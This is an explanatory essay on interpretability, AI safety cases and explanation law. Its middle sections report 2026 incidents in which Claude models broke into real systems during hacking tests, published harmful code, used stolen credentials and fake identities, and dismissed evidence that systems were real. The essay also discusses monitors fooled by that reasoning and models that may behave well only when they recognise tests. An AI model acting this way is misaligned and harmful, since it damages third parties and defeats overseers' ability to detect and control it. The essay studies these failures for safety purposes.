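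In the discussion under the essay, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get round the problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with anything deceptive in it. Another reader replied that explanations so far accounted for about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda added that a part researchers think they understand may still carry information they haven't noticed. The natural language autoencoders published in 2026 explain 60–80% of the variance in activations at one layer, still far short of 99.9%.

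Nanda doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems (those far more capable than people), by interpretability or any other method. Nanda loosely suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The essay is a forecast, and Nanda is unsure whether large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs that people wouldn't. Nanda also expects earlier systems to be much easier to check.

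Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several safeguards, because it may catch faults that other methods miss. Suppose testing catches 80% of serious faults and interpretability catches 30%. If the two methods miss faults independently, only 14% of faults (0.2 × 0.7) go undetected. If interpretability catches only faults that testing also catches, 20% go undetected. A safety case that relies on several methods therefore needs evidence that they miss different faults.

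### Security tests that reached real systems

During tests of their hacking skills in 2026, Claude models acted against real people and companies. Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents on September 9. In each, the model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic is most concerned about the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database.

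In AISI's separate incident, the testers had allowed internet access on purpose. Over four days in July, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. One run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also went beyond its task.

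Nobody discovered these incidents by looking inside a model. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 test records. In August, it found the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in records the search had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

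Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, but they had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The incidents therefore show a gap in the audits' coverage, but they can't be used to measure how often the audits catch the faults they are designed to find. Anthropic's auditors had already reported milder forms of two tendencies that the company now blames for the incidents: recklessness in pursuing a task, and biased reasoning that favours continuing.

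### What explanations added afterwards

Anthropic's first account, on July 30, attributed the incidents mainly to mistakes in running the tests. It relied on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the real internet as a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims about what Claude believed on that reasoning.

The change of view came mostly from behavioural experiments. Researchers took the tool results that Mythos 5 had received during the most serious incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

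The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, adding clues that the system was real. The clues raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on about 45% of the time with or without them. A message stating outright that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing there, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated place to publish.

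Anthropic also used two interpretability methods, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens, to look for doubts that the model had not written down. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. When Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was real.

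These results agree with the behavioural experiments, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder is known to invent details, and the lens scores only single words. In 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied doing harm, the descriptions consistently mentioned rationalising. This could mean the model was making excuses, or it could just describe the text, which argued for continuing. A similar check on an unreleased research model gave slightly better evidence. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and researchers found no reliable sign of it when the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

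A model's written reasoning can either hinder or help a monitor, which may be the most important result for a safety case. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions when given the actions alone, but only about 1% when also given the reasoning, because it accepted the argument that everything was simulated. In the research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

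A developer can multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards only if one is no more likely to fail when another does. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in 21% of runs and a monitor has a 5% miss rate, multiplying suggests that only about 1% of runs would go wrong unnoticed. That estimate may be too low here, because the reasoning that led the model to act also led the monitor to classify the action as harmless.

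### Better training or better recognition of tests

Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when AISI's incident was replayed from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

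Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

Anthropic has some direct evidence for its explanation. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits. In some of these tasks, the goal was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found it more usable and the company suspected that the tasks made a model lazy. It now considers that choice a mistake. When researchers trained a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 further on a wider set of such tasks, its average score for biased reasoning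 fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. The released model scored 4.1.

Those scores also come from simulated tests, so they don't answer AISI's objection. Suppose a newer model would still act harmfully in 80% of real situations like this one, but recognises 60% of the simulated ones as tests and always behaves well in those. It would then act harmfully in 0.4 × 80%, or 32%, of the tests, which is close to what Anthropic measured. These figures are invented, but test recognition alone could produce a drop of this size.

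Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In every run of Anthropic's simulation where a model took a severely harmful action, the model thought the situation was fake in some way. The newer models drew that conclusion less often. A model that thinks it is in a harmless hacking exercise may attack more readily, while one that suspects somebody is checking its conduct may be more careful. The rates of harmful action in simulation could therefore be higher or lower than the rates on real systems.

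More realistic tests would help settle the question. AISI has built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models in this simulation consider that they may be in a test much less often than they do with an earlier tool from Anthropic. Researchers could also use interpretability to suppress the newer models' evaluation awareness and then rerun the simulations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

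The two organisations agree more closely about Mythos 5 itself. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own experiments, in which the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less marked. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real, since that may be only an excuse.

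### Changes after release and faults around the model

A safety case written before release describes the conditions its authors expect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before its own staff could use it widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring that use. Testers could hardly have reproduced long tasks on a live network in one day. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on evaluation before release and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and renewing permission to use them. For the pneumonia detector, a safety case could require a new review whenever a hospital replaces its scanners.

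Even a complete account of a model's internals would not reveal dangers that come from outside the model. In AISI's test, some instructions wrongly prohibited access to the part of the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with these flawed instructions. AISI adds that the flaw doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the model also exceeded its task in some runs where it had everything it needed. The testers had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and they had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

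AISI studied both the model's alignment and its own security arrangements, but it insists that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves (AISI, 2026). It paused its riskiest security tests after the incident. By October, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring, changed how it designs tests and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An inspector can check these claims without understanding the model.

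### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act treats explanation mainly as something people need to use a system properly or challenge its decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must make them clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. They must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of over-relying on it, and override or stop it. Showing overseers a heatmap would not be enough if it left them no better at noticing mistakes, as happened in many experiments.

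Article 86 gives people a separate right to demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation from an organisation if its decision, made using a high-risk system, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*). The right applies to listed uses such as hiring and credit, but not to medical devices that count as high-risk only because product-safety law covers them.

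According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

American guidance on medical devices is less demanding. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles. The principles recommend telling users what a device is for, how its makers developed it, how well it performs and, "when available", the logic behind its output. A manufacturer can follow them without explaining individual results.

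Explanation matters more to whether some software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 American law, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a device if, among other conditions, the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so software that reads X-rays remains a device however well its results are explained.

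### Explanations written to satisfy a policy

A rule that requires explanations also depends on developers being able to write good ones. Abba Omar and colleagues tested this with 124 participants in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Participants had to explain an imaginary device, a smartphone with a special lens, that screens people with diabetes for eye damage. Nurses or volunteers would use it at mobile clinics or in patients' homes. Participants received a working model and a set of eye photographs, and together spent about 1,000 hours on the task.

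The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six policies, which were either short or detailed. In some policies, the stated purpose of the explanations was to help people work with the AI. In others it was to preserve people's dignity, and the rest gave no purpose. The researchers expected the detailed policies to produce better explanations.

Neither the length nor the purpose made a meaningful difference. Most participants could use software such as SHAP and LIME, but the researchers judged most of their explanations meaningless to people without technical training. One participant tried to explain the device with pictures of the layers in a neural network. Another gave unformatted accuracy figures and unlabelled graphs. Most also gave no convincing evidence that they had complied with their policy, and those who complied better did not generally write more meaningful explanations.

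The participants were students, whereas a company might have given the job to a team that included designers and doctors. But the researchers had first interviewed regulators, medical professionals and patients, so they had a good idea of what such readers need. They attribute the poor results partly to a failure to imagine the people who would read the explanations, and recommend changes to developers' training.

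One company that sells a similar eye-screening system reports whether the system detected the disease, what data it used and how good the image was. The company also warns about the system's limits, but doesn't otherwise explain the result. This short report may suit patients better than the students' charts. In the researchers' own work and in earlier studies, people who would use such systems tended not to want detailed technical explanations. They cared more about knowing that a model was involved, what data it used and whether an outside organisation had audited it.
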